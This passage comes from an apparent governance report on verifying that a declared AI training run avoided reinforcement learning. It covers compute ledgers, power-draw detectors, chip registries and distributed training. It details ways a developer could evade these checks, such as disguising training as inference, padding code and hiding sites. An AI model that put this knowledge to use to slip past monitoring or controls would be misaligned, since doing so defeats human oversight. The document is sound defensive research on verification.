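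The record of other programs is probably the most valuable entry for detecting RL. A model has to generate text before it can learn from its own attempts, and predictive training doesn't require this. If the log is complete and records no text generation on any chip during the 145 days, the developer can't have trained the model on its own rollouts in that time. The developer could still have used rollouts that another model produced earlier. The law could cover that case by requiring a certificate for each machine-written file in the dataset, showing which model and filter produced it. Text from the open web has no such certificates, so inspectors would have to rely on archives and sampling.

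Attestation depends on trusting whoever controls the keys and the approved system software, at present usually the chip's maker. A US regulator inspecting a US company might accept Nvidia's signatures, although the company is Nvidia's customer. Under a treaty, China would have to trust an American manufacturer not to help an American developer cheat, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Developers also have to trust the maker, because a hidden weakness in the chip could expose their weights and code.

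Baker and colleagues suggest cancelling the maker's keys and giving the inspectorate authority to approve system software. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and compare them with the published design. This would be slow and expensive, and it might not be enough, since a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single technique for checking how chips are designed and made gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

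Network taps reduce this dependence but don't remove it. If the trusted cluster uses the same type of chip as the developer, a hidden flaw could affect both. To avoid this, the developer could convert its code to run on chips that the inspectorate trusts, or the inspectorate could simulate the developer's chips in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that simulation takes around 10,000 times as much computation as running the code on the real chip. At that rate, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 145 days to check one training step, which is as long as the whole declared run. Inspectors could therefore simulate only very small pieces of a disputed step.

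## Accounting for the developer's compute

A complete log of the exempt run covers only the chips used in it. To check that the developer did no other large run, the inspectorate needs an account of every chip the developer owns or rents. It can ask for a ledger that assigns each chip-hour to a declared use. If the declared uses account for nearly all the chip-hours, too few are left for a second large run on those chips. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

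Compute is easier to account for than data or algorithms. 100,000 chips fill a large data centre, whereas a dataset fits on a shelf of drives, and high-end AI chips have fairly few uses outside AI. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of compute today or in the near future. The amount is much easier to verify than the allocation.

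### Matching the run to the chips

The ledger compares the operations that a declared run needed with the operations that the chips could have supplied. For training, the usual estimate is

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the software computes the gradient. (In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ counts only the weights that each token uses.) On the supply side,

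$$\text{available FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

For the declared run, both formulas give about 5×10^26 FLOP, so the run explains all of the cluster's 347 million chip-hours.

That match is reliable only if the utilisation figure is accurate. Inspectors can count chips, test their peak speed and time the run, but they can't determine a chip's actual rate of computation as easily. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software, with about 50% already common in training. Suppose the developer declares 40% but its software achieves 50%. The run then needs only 278 million chip-hours, leaving 69 million, a fifth of the total, for something else. The cluster could have finished in 116 days and spent 29 days on undeclared work.

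In general, the unexplained share is

$$1 - \frac{U_{\text{declared}}}{U_{\text{actual}}}$$

If the developer declares 40% utilisation, the inspectorate has to be sure that actual utilisation was no higher than about 42.6% to keep this below 6%, and no higher than 40.4% to keep it below 1%. Meta's throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day when it trained Llama 3, so an inspectorate could hardly get below 1% by estimating utilisation alone.

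Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the developer ran its software efficiently. The inspectorate would divide the declared operations by the peak speed and by a deliberately high utilisation, and credit the developer with only that many chip-hours. This removes the incentive to declare a low utilisation, but it creates false alarms. If inspectors assume 50% and an honest developer achieves only 40%, the same 69 million chip-hours go unexplained. The inspectorate could base the assumed utilisation on what similar clusters have achieved, or give the developer technical help to reach it. Since an exempt developer has to apply in advance, the two sides could also agree on a utilisation before the run and investigate shortfalls as they happen, which seems better than disputing them 145 days later.

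Repeated calculations also complicate the count. Training software often computes some intermediate results twice, because fetching stored copies can be slower. The formula above counts only unique operations, known as model FLOP, while a hardware measurement would include the repeats. If the software repeats the whole prediction step, the chips do eight operations per weight per token instead of six. A developer who claimed such repeats without doing them could disguise the purpose of a quarter of the hardware's operations. The inspectorate could cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP, but a cap that forbade all repeats would make training considerably less efficient.

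Lawmakers have to settle such questions in the counting rules. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities could create loopholes in laws with compute thresholds. They propose seven principles for standards that are harder to game and that different companies and countries can apply consistently. They also want standards that don't discourage developers from reducing risks, which matters here because the exempt developer should spend some of its compute on tests.

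### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most concrete plan for such a ledger comes from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026 Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that frontier companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this could work. Their aim is to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable, so they don't distinguish predictors from agents. The procedure has five parts:

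1. **Logging.** The company records every workload in a database, with the chip-hours, chip type, time window and user. Research jobs also list their code and datasets, any AI agent that started them, and any agents or other jobs that they started. Inference jobs, in which a finished model produces output, list the model, the number of tokens, the transcript where the company may keep it, and whether the output feeds into training.
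2. **Classification.** AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. **Conversion.** The company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
4. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the resulting shares, for example every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
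5. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. Classifiers that detect misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. The last 2% goes to serving customer traffic that the company later trains on, which they count as capabilities work.

The conversion in step 3 can understate the developer's compute because chips differ in which workloads they run fastest. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. If a developer reports the lower figure for each server while getting the higher one, half of its operations go unrecorded. The inspectorate could require the declared assignment of work to chips to be close to the most efficient one available. The exempt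 cluster avoids the problem by using a single type of chip, but the developer's other data centres may use several.

A random sample of 30 projects also gives limited protection. A project that used 1% of the compute in the sampled category would have a 26% chance of appearing in any one disclosure. If it kept using that share, its chance of appearing at least once in the ten disclosures that a 145-day run would produce would be 95%, but the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

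Lifland divides the auditor's task into verifying that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and verifying that no compute is used outside its view. Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure is too weak for either task once a company has strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure therefore applies only if the company accepts the stricter audit, not if it merely keeps the log and publishes the shares. On their organisation's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, so the 6% is best treated as a target for designing an audit.

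They also want disclosure to go through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. A company could first include it in the safety framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires, and later move it to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real liability. Executives might still lie, or employees might conspire without their knowledge. But a chief executive who is liable for the numbers has a good reason to check them, and that incentive may be worth as much as the formal audit.

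### Where reinforcement learning appears in the ledger

The compute for an RL stage falls under two entries. Dean and Larsen class the rollouts as internal inference, together with the company's evaluations and its own use of coding agents, and the weight updates as research. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if a developer trains on every rollout, a quarter of the stage's operations count as inference. If it keeps only the best tenth, it has to generate ten tokens for each one it trains on, and inference rises to 77% of the operations, so an inspector who read only the entries for training would miss most of the stage's compute.

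Inference entries may look unrelated to training even when they are part of it. Suppose a developer has a model attempt 1,000 programming problems and runs tests on the answers. This computation was an evaluation if the developer just reports the pass rate and deletes the answers, but it was the first half of an RL stage if the developer trains the model on the answers that passed. The chips, model, tokens and transcripts are identical in both cases. Only the field "feeds into training?" differs, and its correct answer may change months after the computation ended.

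For an exemption, the decisive field in an inference entry is whether the output was used in training, and a yes or no isn't enough. Dean and Larsen want to know how much compute goes into capabilities, so a small flow of outputs into training changes their total very little. Under the model clause, training the exempt model on any outputs selected by score disqualifies it, but the developer may be free to train a small, permitted model in the same way. The entry should therefore name the dataset or model that received the output, and it should stay open for as long as the developer keeps the output. Inspectors could then follow a random sample of inference entries forward to see where the outputs went, and trace machine-written files in the exempt dataset back to their inference entries.

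The field should cover scores as well as text, because the model clause also forbids choosing a checkpoint by its pass rate. The proposed log also lacks this field for monitoring jobs. An exemption would need to add it, because a classifier that grades outputs for misuse could supply a reward as well.

Classification has to be stricter too. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) prefers classifying a harmless activity as capabilities work to missing a harmful one, and an inspectorate should do the same. But the paper also treats activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a limit on a company's total, but not for an exemption, because a forbidden stage of RL may occupy the cluster for less than a minute.

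### Difficult entries

Cloud companies normally bill by the chip-hour, so when a developer rents chips, the inspectorate can compare the cloud company's invoices with the developer's ledger. A developer might split a workload into pieces to stay below a threshold. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, and they conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect it. If the developer rents chips through another company or has a hidden data centre, there may be no invoice to compare, and the inspectorate has to start its search from other evidence.

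Buying model outputs is harder to notice than renting chips. Lifland points out that a company could use other companies' models for its own AI research without that work appearing in its chip-hours. The 1.25 million rollouts of 500 tokens in the earlier example total 625 million tokens, which would cost $6,250 at an assumed price of $10 per million. No financial auditor would query that amount at a company with 100,000 H100s. The ledger should list purchased inference by the token, with the same field for where the output went. Dean and Larsen count external compute among the problems that worry them most, partly because a company can drift into using it without explicit deception. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company isn't using it.

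Customer privacy limits what an auditor can check. Some AI companies let customers choose zero data retention, which means the company doesn't keep their prompts or answers. The log then records how many tokens a model produced but contains no transcript, so an auditor can't confirm by reading it that the traffic really came from a customer. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers account for 21% of compute, including the traffic that the company trains on. If half of that customer compute were under zero retention, about a tenth of the company's total compute would have no transcripts.

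Baker and colleagues suggest several ways around this. Large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request, while small ones could vouch for their use, with identity checks on a sample of them. The company could also store data for only a few days, or send the inspectorate hashes of all its traffic and keep only the items that the inspectorate picked at random. Storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. To limit who reads the records, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates the capture of evidence from its evaluation, which by default runs on machines with no network connection. None of this is needed for the developer's internal inference. Dean and Larsen's log allows zero retention for internal inference too, but an exemption should forbid it, because the rollouts would be part of that inference.

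A developer could inflate its declared total by claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, padding its code with operations that the chips never performed, or declaring a compute-intensive model whose answers could be predicted by one that uses less compute. Baker and colleagues would look for near-identical submissions, examine the code for unused operations, and re-run samples of inference to compare the intermediate results. They think padded code is the hardest of these to detect. Duplicates should be easy to find in the exempt run, since each of its million steps has its own batch and starting weights.

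Some duplication is genuine, however. When a hardware fault stops the run, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. With a checkpoint every six hours, each fault loses three hours of work on average, or 300,000 chip-hours. Twenty such faults would waste 6 million chip-hours, 1.7% of the declared run, on work that does not affect the final weights. The developer should keep records of the abandoned work so that the inspectorate can re-run samples of it as well.

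Idle chips have no workload to log, so under Dean and Larsen's proposal, companies would have to estimate idle capacity. This includes spares kept ready for faults, chips down for repair, and new racks not yet in use. At 7%, it is larger than the 6% error they hope to achieve for the whole ledger, so an unsupported claim that chips were idle shouldn't count as an explanation. Inspectors could seal unused racks, and power meters could show whether the other chips reported as idle were running. Chips can also do work unrelated to AI, such as physics simulations. The simplest rule would be to move that work to other hardware, although Baker and colleagues also discuss ways to verify it in place.

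### How much 6% leaves unexplained

If the error is 6%, the ledger for the declared run leaves about 21 million chip-hours unexplained, equivalent to running the entire cluster for nearly nine days or 6,000 chips for the full 145. A second run as large as the declared one would need almost 17 times as much, so the ledger could be used to rule that out by a wide margin. But at 40% utilisation, the unexplained chip-hours still amount to 3×10^25 FLOP, which is 30 times the ceiling on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty and far more than a useful stage of RL requires.

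Dean and Larsen's estimate applies to all of a company's compute, so if the exempt cluster were half of it, the unexplained remainder for the whole developer would be larger, at 42 million chip-hours over the same period. The inspectorate could reasonably demand a much smaller error on the exempt cluster, which runs one declared program on one type of chip and serves no customers. If the error were 1% on the exempt cluster but still 6% on the other half, about 24 million chip-hours would remain unexplained, 21 million of them outside the building the inspectorate had inspected most closely.

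## Recognising training from power and other physical signals

Most of the ledger's unexplained chip-hours could be on chips that the developer says were serving customers or idle. An inspectorate could test those claims without reading any code by measuring the chips' power draw, because training uses power in a recognisable pattern.

### Why training leaves a rhythm

A training step has three parts: a forward pass for the prediction, a backward pass for the gradient, and an optimiser update that changes the weights. The two passes are mostly arithmetic. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so power dips briefly before the next batch starts. Inference has no backward pass or update, and instead alternates between prefill, in which the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, in which it generates the answer token by token. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) shows both patterns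 in power measurements, along with a regular drop whenever a training program saves a checkpoint.

Chips that train one model together exchange gradients before each new step, so the whole building's power draw rises while they compute and falls while they communicate, often about once a second.

An inspector can record the power use of AI chips with a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a supply cable and picks up the magnetic field of the changing current. The operator can't falsify the reading by changing software. Chips also report their own power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recognised training from such readings with 98.2% accuracy and a 3.06% false-alarm rate, using nine models of Nvidia chip and at most eight chips at a time. But the operator's software reads those numbers and could report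 false ones, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware that nobody has deployed.

### A probe on one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (September 2026) used a coil on a single Nvidia H200 to identify what kind of work the chip was doing. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings per second, covering 17 open-weight models of 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three kinds of fine-tuning, plus 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. Accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the sampling rate.

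An error rate of 3% would be hard to manage at scale. With one verdict per chip every five seconds, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 3,000 wrong verdicts every five seconds. Inspectors could combine many recordings before acting, but this helps only if the errors are independent, and a classifier that misreads a workload once will probably keep misreading it.

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69% on the models for which they give figures. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth hid brief updates to a small add-on within long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught only 48 to 88% of those recordings. Adding a rule that checks for the dip of a single update raised this to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold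 so that it caused no false alarms on their original recordings, so the absence of false alarms there is weak evidence about how often the rule would cause them on other people's recordings.

### A meter on the building

Fitting a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be a big project, so it matters whether one slow meter on the building's power supply would be enough. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied this by simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, since they had no measurements from a real facility. They compared a site running one large hidden training run with the same site running inference instead. In both cases, some smaller training jobs ran in the background.

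The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts, as one slow or overheating chip delays every step. A test that looks for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm wandered by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a slowly changing frequency. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The meter has to take only two readings per second, each averaged over half a second or less.

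A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute recording still means about three false alarms a day at every site. A test that combines recordings over longer periods was designed to flag an innocent site at most once in 1,000 runs, and it raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days.

Most of the eight disguises tested hardly worked. The strongest, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid 73% of five-minute recordings. With it, 13% of runs escaped detection for a whole day, and nearly all of those would have escaped however long the inspectors watched. The disguise also made learning less efficient. A small test model with 30 million weights needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss, and nobody knows if that figure holds for large models.

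Such a penalty would probably deter someone from hiding a 145-day run. It is a much weaker deterrent for an RL stage of 10^23 FLOP, which would take the example cluster 81 minutes instead of 42 if the same penalty applied. The day-long test caught only 44% of the best-disguised runs in their first hour.

The simulated detector also searched only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The declared run takes 12.5 seconds per step, or 0.08 cycles per second, so a hidden run with steps of similar length might fall outside the search. Inspectors could look for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of data. The method assumes that the chips train in sync and that no large battery between them and the meter smooths out the load. If there is a battery, inspectors could move the meter between it and the chips.

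The meter detects a rhythm in power draw that loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that train nothing, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a chip's own power controller. Classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. One load ran complete training steps and then discarded the new weights, so no power sensor could have distinguished it from real training.

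### Comparing chips with their declared work

A detector can learn to recognise the declared work and flag everything else, rather than learn to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart suggested this in 2024, with inspectors reviewing the code whenever a chip's activity matched no approved signature. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested the approach on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings and a language model with 168 million weights.

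Kimpson fitted the detector only to data from idling, prefill and decode. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it also caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among bursts of inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate that would produce about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. The chip was idle for nearly all of that time. Only 28 minutes were decode, and they produced no alarms, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of six an hour. The older approach did worse on prefill, which is also declared work. When Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's disguise-trained classifier from their data, it labelled every prefill window as training.

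The monitor's accuracy depends on the reference recording, which inspectors make on the operator's own chips. If they forget to record idling, the monitor is in alarm 99.97% of the time that the chip is idle. This makes it useless, but the mistake is obvious. It is worse if the operator trains during the recording. Kimpson used one part of the reference to fit the detector and another to set its alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows (about half an hour) in the second part raised the threshold so far that the detector completely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect. The detector gave no extra alarms on declared work and still flagged undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test.

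Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording, spread it over several days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles what a cheater might hide. Spreading it out matters because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of decode from other days.

### Could a sensor distinguish RL from prediction?

All these methods are designed for chips that may only serve customers, where any training is a violation. On the exempt cluster, training is the declared work, so the inspectorate would have to deliberately include it in any accurate reference. Kimpson's results suggest that this would stop the monitor from flagging that kind of training. Once ordinary fine-tuning made up 7% of the windows the detector learned from, the detector stopped flagging it at all.

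Verification would then need a signal that separates predictive training from RL, and none of these studies tested for one. The only training Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning, and their inference was all prefill, with no token generation. Rahman and Tajdari do not include RL with rollouts in their list of training types. The simulated data centre also had no RL, and Kimpson never treated training as permitted work.

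If the same chips write the rollouts and train on them, each RL step combines decode with training (*Jet-RL*, 2026). Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed such steps for a 32-billion-weight model. Writing rollouts took 49% of the average step, and 58% when the answers contained longer reasoning. The power trace should therefore alternate between the patterns of decode and training, and an inspector who saw this on the exempt cluster would have good reason to ask questions.

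RL steps should also vary more in length than pretraining steps. A pretraining batch usually has a fixed size, but *CTRL* (2026) explains that an RL batch isn't ready until all its responses are complete. This variation could help identify RL, but it could also make RL harder to detect with a building meter, since the tracker in the simulation failed because of irregular steps.

Task environments might leave a third sign. If the model writes code and ordinary processors test it, the AI chips may wait while the rest of the server works. Rahman and Tajdari noticed that a wall-socket meter picked up heavy work on ordinary processors that did not appear in the AI chip's own readings. Network taps, rather than power sensors, would detect messages between the chips and the test machines.

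Much of this disappears if the developer generates rollouts on separate machines. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, an open family of language models. In the RL stage, the chips generating rollouts drew about 600 watts each, and their work was "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". The chips doing the updates drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting. To a power sensor, the first group would look like a busy inference service, and the second like mostly idle chips with short bursts of training. Those bursts would be suspicious in a serving centre but easy to overlook among the permitted updates of an exempt run. The two groups can also work at the same time, since RL tolerates slightly outdated rollouts.

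If the rollouts already exist as files, physical signals may not reveal that a model is being trained on them. Training on rollouts filtered for success takes the same operations as training on equally large batches of web pages, and Scher and Thiergart expect chip activity to look much the same whatever the text is about. A power sensor therefore can't help check where the data came from or whether anyone selected it by score.

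Kimpson's equipment would be enough for a first experiment on whether power traces can distinguish RL from predictive training. One could fit the detector to predictive training alone, then run RL on the same chip with the same model and see how often the detector raises an alarm. Until somebody does this, an inspectorate shouldn't count on power traces to enforce a ban on RL within a permitted run.

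### How much computation a meter can rule out

A meter might still limit the amount of hidden work, even if it can't identify the kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight that limit could be. A chip's power draw is

$$P = rF + P_0$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy each one takes, and $P_0$ is overhead such as cooling and idle current. The meter measures only $P$. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, $r$ ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. A little expensive computation can therefore draw exactly as much power as a lot of cheap computation, and a better meter wouldn't help.

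Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter and an operator who ran the declared work in the declared format. In the worst case, the total energy couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in that format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.) That is an upper bound, but in tests they hid 41%. The bound is loosest when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, close to the 40% in the running example.

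The bound falls to 5.9% if the inspectorate re-runs the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and assumes that any hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads in the study. No deployable method for observing the clock speed exists yet, and without knowing the clock speed, re-running the work barely improves on the original figure. If 5.9% applied to the exempt cluster, it would amount to about 7×10^25 FLOP over the 145 days, enough for more than 700 post-training runs of the largest size that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

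## Finding large training runs that were never declared

The checks on the declared run are worth little if the developer can train an agent on other chips. Power meters and ledgers can miss those chips, because a meter covers one building and a ledger covers only the chips that the developer has listed. The inspectorate therefore also has to know where most AI chips are.

A verifier could look for undeclared training runs by searching for secret data centres or by tracking the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips, because a covert data centre may be hard to spot and several small ones can work together as one. The chip supply chain is also narrow. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and that these factories depend on a handful of suppliers for lithography machines and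 memory.

### Counting the chips

The tracking would go roughly as follows:

1. Owners report the chips they have, and inspectors visit the data centres to count them and install cameras.
2. The inspectorate enters each chip in a registry with its serial number, owner and location.
3. Whenever a chip changes hands, moves or breaks down for good, both parties (or the owner, if there is only one) report it.
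4. Manufacturers hand over their production and sales records.
5. Inspectors check that a sample of the registered chips are where the registry places them.
6. The inspectorate reconciles the records. If a manufacturer has sold 1 million chips, and owners have registered 965,000, scrapped 20,000 and have 10,000 in transit, 5,000 are unexplained.

The figure for scrapped chips needs evidence too. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Meta's report of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained a large Llama model. At that rate, the exempt run would have about 7,000 failures. If a tenth of them each destroyed a chip, the developer would scrap about 700 chips. The inspectorate should see those chips before it deletes them from the registry.

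Random visits work well for detecting chips that have left their registered location. As with false training steps, about 300 checks will probably detect at least one missing chip if 1% are missing, although they won't show where the chips went. Random visits can't detect chips that nobody registered, because inspectors draw their sample from the register. Only sales records can show that those chips exist, and Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

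Remote location checks could replace some of the visits. A server sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's private key and answers from another machine. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rates this as the best remote method, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", if inspectors follow up the leads. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

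One shortcoming of using pings to verify an exemption is that they are imprecise. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, but the inspectorate has to know whether it is in the declared building or in a warehouse 20 km away, and a ping can't distinguish the two.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Neither US nor EU law appears to establish a general registry of AI chips. The compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York apply to models and their developers, so they depend on a developer admitting that it has trained a large model. The United States came closest to a rule about hardware with an executive order that was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. According to Rahman, the order and a proposed rule to implement it called for reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s). The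 cluster in the running example would have been close to that threshold.

Of the bills now before Congress, the Chip Security Act comes closest to creating a registry. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require that exported AI chips be covered by a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. Location pings or periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. Rehman, who disclaims legal experience, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. That seems right, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. The Act would also leave out chips that are never exported, which would include all 100,000 in the running example if the developer were American.

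Nvidia staff privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could build the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). An industry association to which Nvidia belongs has called them potentially infeasible. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes this endorsement as the last approval needed, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

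Even if it does, a treaty body couldn't simply take over the system. The bills are export controls aimed at China, and Beijing had denounced them by July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A shared registry would require China to report its own chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, proposes the strictest threshold, which would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

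### Searching for what is missing

Nobody has a good public estimate of how many chips are unaccounted for. CSET considers it indisputable that smugglers are diverting AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries, but says the exact volume is unknown. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of servers and other AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Russian state agency Sputnik. If all of that were H100 servers, at Rahman's price of about $41,000 per chip, it would amount to about 60,000 chips, more than half the size of the exempt cluster.

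Smuggled chips are particularly hard to trace because the manufacturer's records show a sale to a legitimate customer, and later sales leave few formal records. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, and that one that expects a treaty could stockpile chips before the count begins.

The inspectorate can also look for the buildings that would house a hidden cluster. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so a hidden copy of the exempt cluster would draw about 140 megawatts and release nearly all of it as heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for cooling equipment in commercial satellite images and for heat in infrared ones. Grid data could reveal an unexplained load. Customs records might show a region importing far more chips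 than its declared data centres need, and banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware.

Each of these methods can fail. An operator could hide a data centre by building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant. Measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. But inspectors who find an undeclared building full of AI chips don't have to work out what the chips were computing, since the chips shouldn't be there.

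Rahman thinks a data centre big enough for frontier training uses too much power and land to be hidden. No source gives a figure for the largest site that could be hidden. A few thousand chips would draw a few megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory, so a site of that size could probably escape notice unless something else drew attention to it. National intelligence agencies may be better able to find such sites, but they may not be ready. In August 2026 the US think tank IFP was still recommending that they develop ways to monitor other countries' AI compute without those countries' cooperation.

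### Training across many small sites

A developer could avoid building one large hidden site by spreading the run over many small ones. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes, instead of exchanging updates at every step. This reduces traffic enough for ordinary internet connections, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation.

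Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what an evader would need if every site stayed within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, had a home-grade connection and could train for up to two years:

| Size of the run | Sites | Hardware cost | Size of an efficient single-site run with equal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 FLOP |
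| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 FLOP |

The last column matters most for an exemption. A small site can't hold a large model, so the evader trains a small one on far more data than is efficient. For $3.8 billion, it gets a model that the exempt cluster could match in about six days. Distributed training therefore makes it cheap to exceed the draft treaty's 10^24 ceiling, but it is a poor way to secretly build a model as capable as the exempt one.

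The larger figures are extrapolations, because Rahman fitted the efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Rahman considers it a robust finding that evaders could cross the thresholds, but sees substantial uncertainty in the numbers above 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

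In response, MIRI has proposed that its treaty also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them could stay below the treaty's limit on computing power and still hold a large model. Rahman estimates that with this change, an evader would need about five times as many sites, and a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about 50% more.

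MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls it "highly unlikely" that such a network could stay secret. The initial count would leave few spare chips, inspectors could trace a network from one of its sites, and any of the technicians might become a whistleblower. But that article, published a month before the paper, assumes tens of thousands of sites. By the paper's figures, a 10^25 run needs 34 sites, or perhaps 170 with the memory limit. A small, loyal team could look after 34 sites, so the argument that a network has too many sites and technicians to stay secret is convincing only for the largest runs.

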